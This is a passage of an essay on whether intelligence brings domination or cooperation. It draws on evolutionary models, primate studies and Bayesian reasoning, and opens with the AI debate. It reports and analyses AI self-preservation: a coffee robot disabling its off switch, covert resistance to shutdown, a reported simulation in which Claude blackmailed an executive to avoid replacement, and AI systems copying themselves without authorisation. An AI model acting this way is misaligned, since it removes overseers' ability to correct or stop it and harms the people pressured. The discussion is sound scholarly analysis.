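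Boudry and Friederich accept part of Hendrycks's case. If AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money over many generations, selfish and dominant ones would probably emerge. They compare this to domestic animals going feral. Müller and colleagues think it could happen soon, and cite experiments in which AI systems replicated without explicit prompting or broke into other computers to make unauthorised copies. They acknowledge that copying alone is not evolution, which also requires the copies to differ in ways that they pass on. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators would need measurable thresholds to judge how close a system has come to evolving. Boudry expects some AI to go feral eventually, but he predicts a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software,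 with no final victory for the machines.

By Boudry's account, his co-author Friederich is much more worried about AI than he is, and the two had spent years trying to persuade each other. After working on the paper, Friederich became less worried that evolution would make AI selfish, though he still fears other routes to disaster, and Boudry now takes the evolutionary route more seriously. Boudry remains hopeful, and in Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* he imagines docile superintelligent machines guarding humanity against asteroids and hostile aliens. The two can agree about the example of dogs and still disagree about how dangerous AI is, because their paper deliberately leaves out instrumental convergence, which Boudry describes in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) as the most prominent argument for expecting an AI takeover.

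### Instrumental convergence

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro made the argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An agent that wants some future outcome is more likely to get it if it keeps running, has plenty of resources and stops anyone from changing its goal. It therefore has a reason to secure all three, even if nobody gave it a wish to live or to rule. Russell's summary is "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Omohundro concluded that AIs will have "a strong drive toward self-preservation" unless their makers explicitly build them otherwise.

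Invented numbers show how this works. A robot wants only that its owner should get coffee. The coffee arrives with probability 0.95 if the robot stays on and 0.05 if someone switches it off, and there is a 20 per cent chance that someone will. The overall probability of coffee is:

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77

If the robot can disable its off switch without penalty, the probability rises to 0.95. A robot whose only goal is the coffee will disable the switch, even though it doesn't fear death or want status.

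In this example, the argument assumes that the robot cares whether the coffee arrives after the robot has stopped running. It also assumes that the robot knows about the switch, can prevent its use, and does not care about its owner's wish to have a working switch. If a second robot would fetch the coffee just as reliably, the first has no reason to stay on.

This reasoning does not rely on the biological record. It would be equally valid on a planet where no animal had ever fought another, so peaceful elephants do not count against it. It is also consistent with Zador and LeCun's main premise, that intelligence does not supply an agent's final goal. Their comparison with horns fails because an intelligent agent, unlike a horn, can work out that control would be useful.

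But an agent can have a reason to avoid shutdown without having a drive to dominate. Seizing control is risky, particularly for an agent weaker than its opponents, and such an agent may get more coffee made by cooperating with them. On this argument, an agent would seek to dominate only where domination is the best available means to its goals, which depends on its power and on what else it values.

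### Boudry on the word "goal"

Boudry thinks the argument depends on confusing two meanings of "goal", which he sets out in *What Does AI Want?*. Evolved creatures have drives that persist from one situation to the next and come with a sense of self and a deep urge to survive. A computer program has narrow targets that apply only in a particular context. A chess program "wants" checkmate in this second sense, and it will not resist if someone unplugs it one move before it wins. According to Boudry, people who fear AI start with goals of the second kind but draw conclusions that hold only for the first.

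In Human Progress, Boudry recommends that developers give AI systems goals that apply only while the system is running and that remain subject to further instructions. A coffee-fetching robot with such a goal would treat being switched off as the end of its task, so it would gain nothing by disabling the switch. So he is right that instrumental convergence does not follow from intelligence alone.

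The chess program, though, provides no evidence about how a system would behave if it knew about its plug and could act on that knowledge. The program's options are all chess moves, and its calculations include neither the plug nor the person holding it, so it does not resist being unplugged.

Many goals also fall between Boudry's two kinds. The coffee robot has no sense of self and no evolved drives, yet it disables its switch. It needs only an outcome that it pursues as circumstances change. Companies have good commercial reasons to build systems like that, since an agent that can finish a long project despite obstacles is worth more than one that gives up at the first. Developers also train such a system and then try to infer from its behaviour what it has learned, rather than writing out its goals line by line. Boudry suggests a rule that any resistance to shutdown sets the system's reward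 to zero, but if that rule depends on someone noticing the resistance, the system still has a reason to resist in ways no one will notice.

Boudry discusses an apparent case of resistance in a simulation where Anthropic's model Claude, playing an email agent at a fictional company, discovered that an executive planned to replace it and threatened to expose the executive's affair. Boudry calls this role-play, because the scenario pointed heavily towards blackmail and the model continued the story as human writers would have. He may well be right, but then the behaviour still came from evolved creatures, through their writing. A machine could imitate a wish to survive without having evolved one, which undermines Zador and LeCun's inference that machines will not try to dominate because they did not evolve. Boudry thinks the imitation is reason enough not to give today's agents unrestricted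 access to email and bank accounts.

### Evidence from a single history

Zador and LeCun compare elephants, orangutans and humans, which are all mammals. Testosterone is much older than mammals and is linked to competition between males in birds and reptiles too. Elephants and orangutans may therefore have inherited this link from a common ancestor, and so count as little more than one case. The domestication cases are no more independent, because dogs, cattle, sheep and pigs are also mammals and humans bred them all.

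One clear case is enough to show that intelligence and the drive to dominate can vary independently. Dog breeds provide such a case, as do male and female elephants, even if they share recent common ancestors.

Evidence from Earth's animals cannot test the claim that only natural selection produces the drive to dominate. Boudry writes that before reading Hendrycks he had always assumed selection was the only way to get selfishness, or at least the most plausible one. But natural selection produced every animal, whether or not it sought rank. Until people began to build machines that act on their own, every agent had that origin, so no case could have contradicted his assumption.

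Boudry and Friederich extend their view to other planets, arguing that intelligent aliens would probably share human vices because natural selection is ruthlessly competitive and is the only known natural process that creates complex function. This inference relies on a theory of how selection works, the kind of justification Mariscal asks for, so it does not need a large sample of planets. But the same theory allows altruism and cooperation to evolve under certain conditions, and one planet is not enough to tell how often those conditions arise.

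## The view that intelligence goes with cooperation

Intelligence is one condition that may favour cooperation. An animal that remembers who helped it can return favours to strangers without being easy to exploit. Several biologists think the difficulty of cooperating also made some animals intelligent in the first place.

### Returning favours

A human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about 20 per cent of its oxygen. Natural selection should have kept such a demanding organ small unless it brought large benefits. In *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012) tested whether cooperation could provide those benefits. Helping selectively is often best because it lets an individual gain from mutual help without being exploited, but it takes memory and judgement.

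Each agent in their simulation is a small artificial neural network, a program that passes numbers through linked nodes. It takes in its own and its opponent's payoffs from the last round and outputs the probability that it will cooperate in the next. It can have up to ten nodes that calculate and up to ten more that store earlier results, which give it a memory. An agent with none of these nodes always repeats its first move. McNally and colleagues measure intelligence by the number of nodes, much as zoologists use brain size. This number measures how complex an agent's behaviour could be, so an agent with a large network can still play badly.

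The agents play one of two games, with these payoffs in each round:

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 each | 5 each |
| Both defect | 2 each | 1 each |
| Only one cooperates | 1 for the cooperator, 7 for the defector | 2 for the cooperator, 8 for the defector |

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player does better by defecting, whatever the other player does. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind the same snowdrift. Each would rather the other shovelled, but shovelling alone is better than staying stuck. If players met only once, evolution would lead to no cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and to cooperation about a quarter of the time in the snowdrift game.

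In each generation, all 50 agents in a population played repeated rounds against one another. An agent's fitness was its average payoff minus a penalty for the size of its network, and fitter agents left more offspring. Mutations could add or remove nodes. McNally and colleagues ran each game ten times, for 50,000 generations each time.

Many of the evolved agents played something like tit-for-tat, copying the opponent's last move, and some of these waited for two or more defections before retaliating. Selection for larger networks was strongest when cooperation was rising above the level expected from a single meeting. Once many agents had complex strategies, others needed complex strategies to do well against them, which led to an arms race.

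Deception evolved in the same arms race, with some agents cooperating at first and then defecting. Because an agent with a good memory could work out what kind of opponent it faced, opponents benefited from disguising themselves.

The simulation therefore only partly supports the idea that intelligence brings cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, more intelligent populations cooperated less on average (a correlation of −0.23). In the snowdrift game they cooperated more, but the correlation was negligible (0.009). In both games, intelligence made cooperation fluctuate more widely, and the more intelligent populations reached the highest levels of cooperation but did not sustain them. Agents that returned favours made cooperation common, which allowed agents that always cooperated to spread, since they did well without the fitness penalty of a large network. Defectors then exploited them,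 and cooperation collapsed.

The agents can only cooperate or defect. The simulation can show that cooperation is enough to favour intelligence, but not that cooperation made apes or crows intelligent, since toolmaking or finding food might have done so instead. It also has no groups or fighting, so it cannot show how clever cooperators would treat outsiders.

### Hunting together and fighting together

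In *Collective action and the collaborative brain* (2015), the mathematical biologist Sergey Gavrilets models many groups whose members can put effort into a shared task. Members of a group share the reward equally, so each is tempted to let the others do the work.

Gavrilets represents the ability to collaborate by a number, α. If all n members of a group make the same effort x, the group's strength is:

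X = n^α × x

When α is 1, eight people have the strength of eight. When it is 0.5, they get in each other's way and have the strength of about three. When it is 1.5, they have the strength of nearly 23.

The groups face one of two kinds of task. "Us versus nature" covers things like hunting and defence against predators, where a group's success hardly depends on its neighbours. "Us versus them" covers competition with neighbouring groups over land, food or mates. The chance of success (or, against other groups, the share of the prize) is:

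against nature: X / (X + X₀)

against other groups: X / (total strength of all the groups)

Here X₀ is the strength that gives a group an even chance.

When a group struggles against nature, one person's extra effort may raise the group's chances too little to be worthwhile for that person. Suppose that a group has eight members, that success is worth 1 to each of them, that each unit of effort takes 1 away from whoever makes it, and that X₀ is 4. By Gavrilets's formula, nobody will make any effort unless α exceeds about 1.67, so the group must be very good at collaborating before its members have any reason to start. At that value of α, eight people working together have the strength of 32.

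Only relative strength matters in competition between groups. If every group is idle, a group that makes the slightest effort takes nearly everything. The others then have to respond, so groups in the model always end up making some effort. When α is low, roughly one member per group does nearly all of it. Gavrilets compares this with chimpanzees, where a few "impact hunters" and "impact patrollers" do most of the work.

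Gavrilets then lets α evolve, with a penalty for individuals who have more of it. Better collaboration multiplies a group's effort, so it adds almost nothing when the group makes hardly any effort. α therefore evolves only in favourable conditions when groups struggle against nature, but it gives an advantage against other groups even when everyone's effort is small. For groups of eight, the formula predicts that α will rise if the penalty is below about 0.3. In the simulations Gavrilets illustrates, α rose when the penalty was 0.2 and stayed low when it was 0.4.

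Gavrilets concludes that human ancestors probably first became good at collaborating by competing with their neighbours, and only later used the skill for hunting. Alexander also thought that conflict between groups drove human intelligence, but he believed that hunting came first.

Intelligence and cooperation rise together in this model, but rivalry between groups starts the increase. The rivalry need not be violent, since the same formula would describe groups racing to reach fruit trees. The model does assume that groups replace one another quickly, with the offspring of successful groups taking the places of failed ones in every generation. Gavrilets leaves open whether the results would hold if replacement were less frequent. It probably was, since hunter-gatherer groups seldom die out and people regularly move between them.

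### The killing of tyrants

The primatologist Richard Wrangham focuses more on how people treated members of their own group. In *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression* (2019), he distinguishes two kinds of aggression. Reactive aggression is an impulsive response, as when a man lashes out at someone who has insulted him. Proactive aggression is planned, so the attacker can choose a moment when the victim is unable to fight back. The two involve different brain mechanisms, so selection can reduce one without reducing the other.

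Wrangham argues that this happened to humans. People fight within their own groups between a hundred and a thousand times less often than chimpanzees or bonobos do. *Homo sapiens* skulls from about 300,000 years ago onward have shorter faces, smaller teeth and lighter brow ridges than those of earlier humans. Domesticated animals tend to differ from their wild ancestors in similar ways. Wrangham calls the process self-domestication because, in his view, life among other humans selected against reactive aggression, without an outside breeder.

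It is hard to see how such selection could start. In most primate groups with several males, the best fighter becomes the alpha male and fathers more than his share of the young. Wrangham considers nine explanations and finds that several fail for the same reason. Even if females avoid a bully or other males refuse to hunt with him, he can still take food and mates by force, and only a coalition could stop him.

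To form a coalition against an alpha without getting hurt, someone who resents him has to find out whether others feel the same, agree with them on a time and place, and trust them to turn up. Chimpanzees cannot tell one another any of this. Wrangham argues that once human ancestors had sophisticated language, weak males could arrange to kill a strong one at little risk to themselves. Hunter-gatherers on every inhabited continent have executed people, and the victims are often bullies. If this went on for thousands of generations, men with violent tempers would have left fewer descendants.

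In *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, Wrangham (2021) extends the argument to cooperation in general. A group that could safely kill its strongest member could kill anyone, including people it thought selfish or troublesome, so people began to protect themselves by sharing food and following the rules. Wrangham builds on the work of the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who thought that chimpanzees could also gang up to remove a despot.

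Wrangham disagrees with Boehm about the chimpanzees, and the records seem to support Wrangham. Boehm had collected reports of 13 severe attacks by gangs of chimpanzees on males of their own group. The alpha was among the attackers in six and the victim in three. In one of those three, an alpha called Pimu had already been wounded in a fight with a rival when four other males arrived and attacked him. Pimu died, and Alofu, who had led the attack, became the new alpha. The chimpanzees had replaced one dominant male with another, whereas human executions can leave a group with no alpha.

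The evidence about human prehistory is much thinner. *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution* quotes Wrangham's admission that nobody can calculate how often people executed one another in the distant past. Nobody knows either when language became good enough for people to conspire. Biologists also disagree about whether domesticated animals share a set of traits, and *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* disputes that selection for tameness produced them. If selection for tameness did not produce these traits, short faces are weak evidence that early humans were becoming tamer.

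Male bonobos are much less aggressive than male chimpanzees, although bonobos have no language. Wrangham suggests that female bonobos were able to live together in larger parties and defend one another against violent males. Language may have helped make human males less aggressive, but bonobos show that this can happen without it.

If Wrangham is right, intelligence made planned violence easier, and people used planned violence to suppress the impulsive kind. Even then, intelligence did not simply make people peaceful, because the ability to agree on a victim and arrange an ambush would be just as useful against a neighbouring group.

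### Generosity and war

People often give to strangers and help members of their group even when doing so leaves them worse off. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, the economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles (2007) show how war could have produced this generosity, so it is not necessarily evidence against a warlike past.

The simulated people carry two genes. One makes a person an altruist, who gives up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02 that all 26 adults in the group share. The altruist's own share is less than 0.001, so altruists do worse than non-altruists in the same group. The other gene makes a person parochial, meaning hostile to other groups. Parochial people also do worse, because they miss the benefits of peaceful contact with outsiders. Only people who are both altruistic and parochial will fight, because a parochial person who is not an altruist won't risk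 death for the group.

Twenty groups meet in pairs. A meeting is more likely to turn hostile the more parochial people there are, and a hostile meeting is more likely to become a war if one side has a larger proportion of fighters. If fighters make up 70 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other, a hostile meeting has a 30 per cent chance of becoming a war, in which 14 per cent of the fighters on both sides die. If the stronger group wins, three-quarters of the survivors on the losing side also die, and the winners' offspring take their places.

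Neither gene can spread without the other, because altruism loses out within the group and parochialism is useless if nobody will fight. Together they can spread through conquest. The population spends most of its time in one of two states:

- In the peaceful state, about 4 per cent of people are parochial altruists and about a quarter of meetings between groups are hostile. Most people are tolerant and give nothing to the shared good.
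- In the warlike state, about two-thirds of people are parochial altruists and about three-quarters of meetings are hostile. War kills 3.6 per cent of the population in each generation.

The population can move from peace to war in less than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

If generosity can evolve because of war, people's generosity is not evidence that their ancestors were peaceful. It is not good evidence of war either, since cooperation can also evolve without war, as in Frank's model of policing. Choi and Bowles deliberately left out some other ways altruism can spread, so their model was bound to make peaceful people look selfish. Even so, tolerant people in the model cooperate with tolerant outsiders to their mutual benefit.

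Choi and Bowles say they have no evidence that the two genes exist. Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025) write in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* that most scholars now consider the genetic version of the model implausible. Wrangham objects that chimpanzees die in attacks between groups at roughly the same rate as mobile hunter-gatherers, so war alone cannot easily explain why only humans became so docile within their own groups.

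The model could still describe how attitudes spread through learning. Böhm and colleagues tested this version in five studies with 1,121 people. They measured generosity by how people divided money between themselves and a member of their own group, and parochialism by how they divided it between a member of their group and an outsider. Among the Nyangatom of Ethiopia, people who lived near hostile neighbours were more generous to other Nyangatom than people farther away, but no more parochial. Americans were more parochial towards groups they saw as in sharp conflict with their own, but no more generous to their own side. Each result fits only half of the model's prediction that generosity and parochialism both increase with conflict.

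Among German students, German football fans and American party supporters, generous people were on average less parochial, with correlations of about 0.5. This counts against the idea that kindness to one's own group generally comes with hostility to others. But the football fans who were both generous and parochial were the most willing to pay to help their own side at the other's expense, as one would expect from the model.

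Intelligence plays no part in Choi and Bowles's model, whose agents have two genes and do not think. Chimpanzees also combine loyalty with hostility. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* (Lemoine, Samuni and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence that they cooperate and stay close together when outsiders threaten. So human intelligence is not needed for this combination, though it may affect how large the groups become and how much damage they can do.

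### Cooperation without much intelligence

Ants are a problem for any simple link between cooperation and intelligence. Leafcutter ants live in colonies of up to several million and grow fungus for food, though each ant's brain is smaller than a grain of sand. Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, gave ants and people the same task of manoeuvring a large load through an awkward space. No single ant could grasp the whole puzzle, yet ants did better in larger groups. People did better than ants on average, but larger groups of people did worse than smaller ones. When the experimenters restricted communication, groups of people chose the most obvious moves so that they could agree, and did worse as a result. Intelligent individuals may therefore find it harder to act together unless they can talk.

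Ant workers are usually close relatives, so selection can favour helping even if they don't remember past favours. McNally and colleagues suggest that close relatedness may even hold intelligence back, because animals that help one another unconditionally have little need to judge whom to help. They cite an earlier suggestion that the most cooperative species lie at both ends of the scale of intelligence, with microbes and social insects at the low end and humans, some other primates, whales and birds at the high end. If so, a cooperative species need not be intelligent. The example of ants doesn't contradict the narrower claim that intelligence helps unrelated animals cooperate when they could cheat one another.

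### Cooperation beyond Earth

The Fermi paradox is the puzzle that the universe seems to have many places where civilisations could arise, yet nobody has found a sign of one. In *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, Vallstrom (2026, first posted 2024) suggests that old civilisations are too cooperative and too well supplied to spread everywhere.

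Vallstrom starts with why hunters share meat. The Hadza of Tanzania kill large game about once every 37 hunting days in the wet season. A hunter with more meat than he can use loses little by giving some away, and the people he feeds may later feed him. As a society grows richer, more wealth adds less and less to its members' lives, so they give up less by cooperating. A very old civilisation would have little to gain from another million stars, and good reason to leave them alone. Vallstrom expects the same of any superintelligent machines that succeeded it.

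Some of the argument for this view does not depend on humans. If each independent attempt succeeds half the time, a second attempt raises the chance of success from 50 to 75 per cent, while a tenth adds only about a tenth of a percentage point. This arithmetic holds on any planet, and so does the geometric limit on colonists, who cannot multiply exponentially for ever because each needs room. The case for sharing also rests on general evolutionary reasoning.

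The argument that wealth leads to restraint rests on human history alone. Vallstrom's evidence that extra wealth soon stops adding much to well-being comes from surveys of people and nations. The evidence that richer societies become more cooperative consists of falling homicide rates, changing attitudes to women and minorities, and experiments in which people divide money. Falling birth rates in modern countries support the idea that rich societies need not keep growing. Vallstrom assumes that humans are typical when applying these trends to other civilisations, but a single case cannot test that assumption.

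Human history does not fit the argument very well either. Homicide has fallen in much of Europe since the sixteenth century, but Vallstrom cites a study that found no statistically significant fall in war deaths relative to population. In the nineteenth century, some of the world's richest countries conquered most of Africa while their own citizens were becoming less likely to murder one another. This is closer to Choi and Bowles's picture of peace at home and war abroad.

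The explanation also has to cover nearly every civilisation. Vallstrom estimates that one sending out probes at a tenth of the speed of light could colonise the whole Milky Way in about 500,000 years. If there have been a thousand civilisations and 99 per cent stayed at home, ten would still have set out. The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman had suggested that aggressive civilisations would destroy themselves before they could spread that far, but Vallstrom relies on restraint instead.

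## The view that a single history supports no general law

Vallstrom has to assume that humans are typical of civilisations, and most arguments from Earth's history to intelligence in general need a similar assumption. Sceptics think no such assumption is justified. Earth provides very few independent cases, and how people group those cases can change the answer.

### One example of life

As Cleland explains in *The Quest for a Universal Theory of Life*, the N = 1 problem is that biologists have studied only one example of life, because all known species descend from a common ancestor. A feature that all these species share may reflect a law of nature, or it may be an accident they inherited from that ancestor. Without unrelated life for comparison, it is hard to tell which.

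There are also scientific reasons to suspect that the one example is unusual. Biochemists have shown that life could have used at least somewhat different molecules, and Cleland mentions proposals for metabolism and heredity based on elements other than carbon. Most theories of life also draw on plants and animals, which evolved later and are less varied than bacteria and archaea, two groups of single-celled microbes. Cleland writes that much of biology therefore rests on "an unrepresentative subsample of a single example of life".

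In *Is a General Theory of Life Possible?* (2013), Cleland imagines a scientist trying to learn what mammals are like by studying only zebras. The scientist might decide that all mammals have hooves and stripes, and might dismiss mammary glands because only the females have them. Someone who studies intelligence only in humans is in a similar position. War and social rank are conspicuous in human history, but they could be as incidental to intelligence as stripes are to mammals.

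Cleland considers it premature to conclude that life has no general laws, and worries that biologists who accept that conclusion will stop looking. She wants them to search for life with a separate origin, on other planets or in some overlooked part of this one. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould also wanted a second example, as he explained in an essay for Time. He argued that an asteroid can explain the dinosaurs' extinction without a general law of extinction, but that a claim about life everywhere needs a repeat of the experiment. He did not accept life's early appearance on Earth as evidence that it arises easily, because "good luck in one try proves nothing".

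Cleland's argument is about life as a whole. Intelligence evolved long after life's common ancestor, so Earth may have more than one independent case of it. Crows and apes, for example, may have become intelligent separately. But Earth has only one case of a technological civilisation.

Cowie (2025) points out in *Optimism in the Search for Extraterrestrial Life?* that generalising from one case would also justify absurd conclusions. If people could infer that life is common on other planets just because Earth has it, they could infer the same about shoelaces. Likewise, anyone who concludes from human history that intelligent species make war could conclude on the same grounds that they have ten fingers. Most people would accept the inference about war more readily, presumably because they already have some idea why intelligent creatures would fight but no idea why they would need ten fingers.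 If so, that background belief supports the conclusion far more than the human case does.

### How far one case can change an opinion

Bayesian statistics makes it possible to measure how much the background belief matters. Let p be the share of intelligent lineages that are aggressive. A prior is a probability distribution that describes what someone believes about p before seeing the evidence, and a posterior describes what that person should believe afterwards. A convenient family of priors is the beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), which has an average of a / (a + b). After someone observes s aggressive lineages and f peaceful ones, the average becomes:

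(a + s) / (a + b + s + f)

The numbers a and b therefore work like imaginary cases that the person has already counted.

The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If humans count as one aggressive case, the average value of p rises from 1/2 to 2/3. There is then a 95 per cent probability that p lies between about 0.16 and 0.99, a range that excludes very little.

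Someone else might expect aggression to be rare among intelligent lineages and start from Beta(1, 9), which has an average of 1/10. The human case raises this average to 2/11, or about 0.18, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.03 to 0.45. The table shows how the two averages would change with larger samples, which are invented.

| Independent cases | Average with the uniform prior | Average with the Beta(1, 9) prior |
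|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1, aggressive | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| 20, of which 14 aggressive | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 200, of which 140 aggressive | 0.70 | 0.67 |

After 200 cases these two people would nearly agree, but after one they still hold more or less the opinions they started with.

Statisticians have other ways to represent ignorance besides the uniform prior. One of them, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to values near 0 and 1, and updating it on the human case produces an average of 3/4.

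A single case also gives little support to a strict law. Suppose the law is that all intelligent lineages are aggressive, and the alternative is that half of them are. One aggressive case is twice as probable under the law as under the alternative, so someone who gave the law a 10 per cent chance should now give it about 18 per cent. Ten independent cases, all aggressive, would favour the law by a factor of 1,024.

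Even counting humans as one aggressive case is debatable. Wrangham found that people fight within their own groups far less often than chimpanzees do, but people also wage war. Someone who classified humans by daily life in a village could reasonably record them as peaceful, and the uniform prior would then give an average of 1/3.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, show that one case can badly mislead even a careful reasoner. They imagine a woman, Alice, who has spent her life in a jail cell. She knows that she is Welsh and that Wales and the United States exist, but not how many people live in either. If she starts with a uniform prior for the Welsh share of their combined population, she should think it 75 per cent likely that Wales is the larger country. In fact the United States has about a hundred times as many people. Alice's calculation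 is correct, and it would serve most people in her position well, because most of them would be American. Applied to the human case with a uniform prior, the same calculation gives a 75 per cent probability that most intelligent lineages are aggressive, but nobody knows whether humans belong to the majority, like the Americans in this example, or to the minority, like the Welsh.

### The comparison with the origin of life

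Astronomers have argued for decades about a similar inference. Life appeared on Earth soon after the planet became habitable, and many people have concluded from this that it must arise easily. *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth* (Spiegel and Turner, 2011) tested how much this conclusion depends on the evidence.

They assume that life arises at random at a constant rate, λ, measured in origins per billion years. The probability of an early start, for a given λ, is then:

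(1 − e^(−λt₁)) / (1 − e^(−λt₂))

Here t₁ is the longest time life could have taken to appear once Earth was habitable, and t₂ is the time within which it had to appear for people to exist by now. The denominator is there because observers could not exist on a planet of Earth's age if life had started too late for them to evolve.

This probability is close to 1 if λ is very large and close to t₁ / t₂ if λ is tiny. The early start can therefore favour a high rate over a very low one by a factor of at most about t₂ / t₁. On Spiegel and Turner's optimistic assumptions, t₁ is 0.2 billion years and t₂ is 3 billion, so the factor is 15. On one set of conservative assumptions, the times are 0.8 and 0.9 billion years, so the factor is only 1.1.

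Spiegel and Turner then compare three priors, using the optimistic figures and rates of up to 1,000 origins per billion years:

- A prior that is uniform in λ makes it nearly certain from the start that life arises easily, and the evidence hardly changes that.
- A prior that is uniform in 1/λ, the average wait for life to appear, makes it nearly certain that life is rare, and again the evidence hardly matters.
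- A prior that is uniform in the logarithm of λ gives equal weight to each power of ten between 0.001 and 1,000. With this prior, the early start does change the result. The probability that λ is below one origin per billion years falls from 50 per cent to about 12 per cent.

Spiegel and Turner prefer the logarithmic prior because nobody knows even roughly how large λ is. But that prior requires a minimum rate, and a lower minimum makes it more probable that life is rare. An earlier analysis by Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis had found that life was probably common on Earth-like planets. Spiegel and Turner showed that Lineweaver and Davis had implicitly assumed a uniform prior, and that this prior, not life's early start on Earth, accounted for almost all of their result.

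A second origin of life would be far more informative. If life had arisen independently on Mars within half a billion years, Spiegel and Turner's model would favour high rates over a rate of 0.001 by a further factor of about 2,000. Our existence guarantees that we find life on Earth but not on Mars, so a discovery there would not have the same bias.

More detail about the one known case is less useful than evidence about other cases. Chen and Kipping (2018), in *On the Rate of Abiogenesis from a Bayesian Informatics Perspective*, compared three kinds of new evidence: older traces of life on Earth, laboratory experiments that fail to create life, and a survey of Earth-like planets. Only the survey could set both an upper and a lower limit on the rate at which life begins. Similarly, even if archaeologists established exactly when humans began to wage war, that would not show how many other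 intelligent lineages fight.

The early start has become stronger evidence since Spiegel and Turner wrote. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, compares the hypothesis that life arises quickly with the hypothesis that it arises slowly. When life appears early enough, his formula for the lowest odds in favour of a quick origin is:

lifespan of the biosphere / (2 × time life took to appear)

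Kipping estimates the total lifespan of Earth's biosphere at 5.3 billion years. Fossils show that life took no more than 0.7 billion years to appear, which gives odds of about 4 to 1 that life starts quickly rather than slowly on planets like Earth. Moody and colleagues' date for the last universal common ancestor cuts the time to 0.2 billion years and raises the odds to 13 to 1, above the conventional threshold of 10 to 1 for strong evidence.

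One history can therefore provide strong evidence for some claims. But odds of 13 to 1 would not persuade someone who first thought a slow origin a thousand times more probable than a fast one, because that person should still think it about 77 times more probable. Kipping also warns that further study may overturn the ancestor's date, and that planets like Earth may be rare. Brewer and colleagues still think life could be very scarce.

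The case for aggression is weaker than the case for an easy origin of life. Kipping can use the date when life began, and a surprisingly early date can be strong evidence, whereas the human example provides only a yes or no on aggression. Even the timing of intelligence is weak evidence. Kipping's earlier paper, *An objective Bayesian analysis of life's early start and our late arrival*, found odds of only 3 to 2 that intelligence is rare.

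### Which cases to count

People often choose a prior by looking at how common something is in a larger group. The reference-class problem, which the philosopher Hans Reichenbach discussed in the first half of the twentieth century, is how to choose that group. For example, a marathon runner who smokes belongs to both the class of smokers and the class of marathon runners, which have different rates of heart disease.

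Estimates of human violence have the same problem. Across mammals, killing by members of the same species accounts for about 0.3 per cent of deaths on average, while the estimate for humans, based on their place in the family tree, is 2 per cent. Popular Science's *How Humans Evolved To Hurt Each Other* reports that the biologist José María Gómez and colleagues also inferred rates for the ancestors of six nested groups, from apes to all mammals. If killings made up 3 per cent of deaths in a human society, it would be ten times as violent as the average mammal but only 1.5 times as violent as its ancestry predicts. Both comparisons are accurate, and the death records give no reason to prefer one over the other.

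Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. That works for the runner if doctors have studied enough marathon runners who smoke, but it does not always pick out one class. Great apes and tool-making animals overlap, but neither group contains the other, and their rates of killing may differ. Another problem is the shortage of cases. The class that most resembles a technological species on another planet is technological species, which has one known member. A larger class, such as mammals, provides plenty of data but may be irrelevant.

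The philosopher Alan Hájek argues that the reference class problem arises in some form for every major interpretation of probability, so treating probability as a degree of belief instead of a frequency does not avoid it. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, similarly argues that a doctor who describes a probability as personal confidence about one patient still has to decide which facts about the patient should affect it.

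According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, statistical methods can greatly reduce the reference class problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, though they cannot solve it for a single individual. An insurer that groups drivers badly will find out when the claims come in, but nobody can check a grouping of technological species that way.

Brewer and colleagues argue that the problem is only apparent when someone reasons from their own existence. Suppose Alice treats herself as a random member of the world's population instead of a random inhabitant of two countries. The Welsh share of the world is the British share of the world multiplied by the Welsh share of Britain, so her evidence bears on all three proportions, and choosing a larger class only changes which of them she is estimating. This seems right, as long as the class is at least as large as the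 group she is asking about. But it doesn't settle whether a biologist should predict human violence from mammals or from close relatives. The biologist already knows the frequencies in several groups and has to choose between them, whereas Alice is trying to learn the size of the groups she belongs to.

The choice of reference class can matter even when people agree on the facts. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) places the early Earth in the class of Earth-like planets where life had not yet begun. The argument is that nothing distinguished Earth from the others before life arose, so it can represent them all, and its history strongly favours a quick origin. Spiegel and Turner place Earth among the planets where life began early enough to produce observers, and find the same history inconclusive.

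### Causes as a guide

Knowing what causes an outcome can be a good reason to prefer one class of cases to another. Cowie says we can find out how likely something is by counting how often it happens in a representative sample or by understanding the mechanism that produces it. Understanding the mechanism also shows us which similarities matter.

Infanticide, for example, benefits male lions only because a mother who loses her cubs can mate again sooner, so a male would gain nothing from it in a species whose females breed once a year whatever happens to their young. A biologist predicting infanticide in a little-known mammal should therefore compare that mammal with species whose females can breed again sooner after losing their young, even if those species are no closer to it in size or diet.

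Causal knowledge of this kind can come from many observations and experiments on one planet. It weakens the sceptic's case, because a well-understood mechanism may be a better basis for prediction than a count of family trees.

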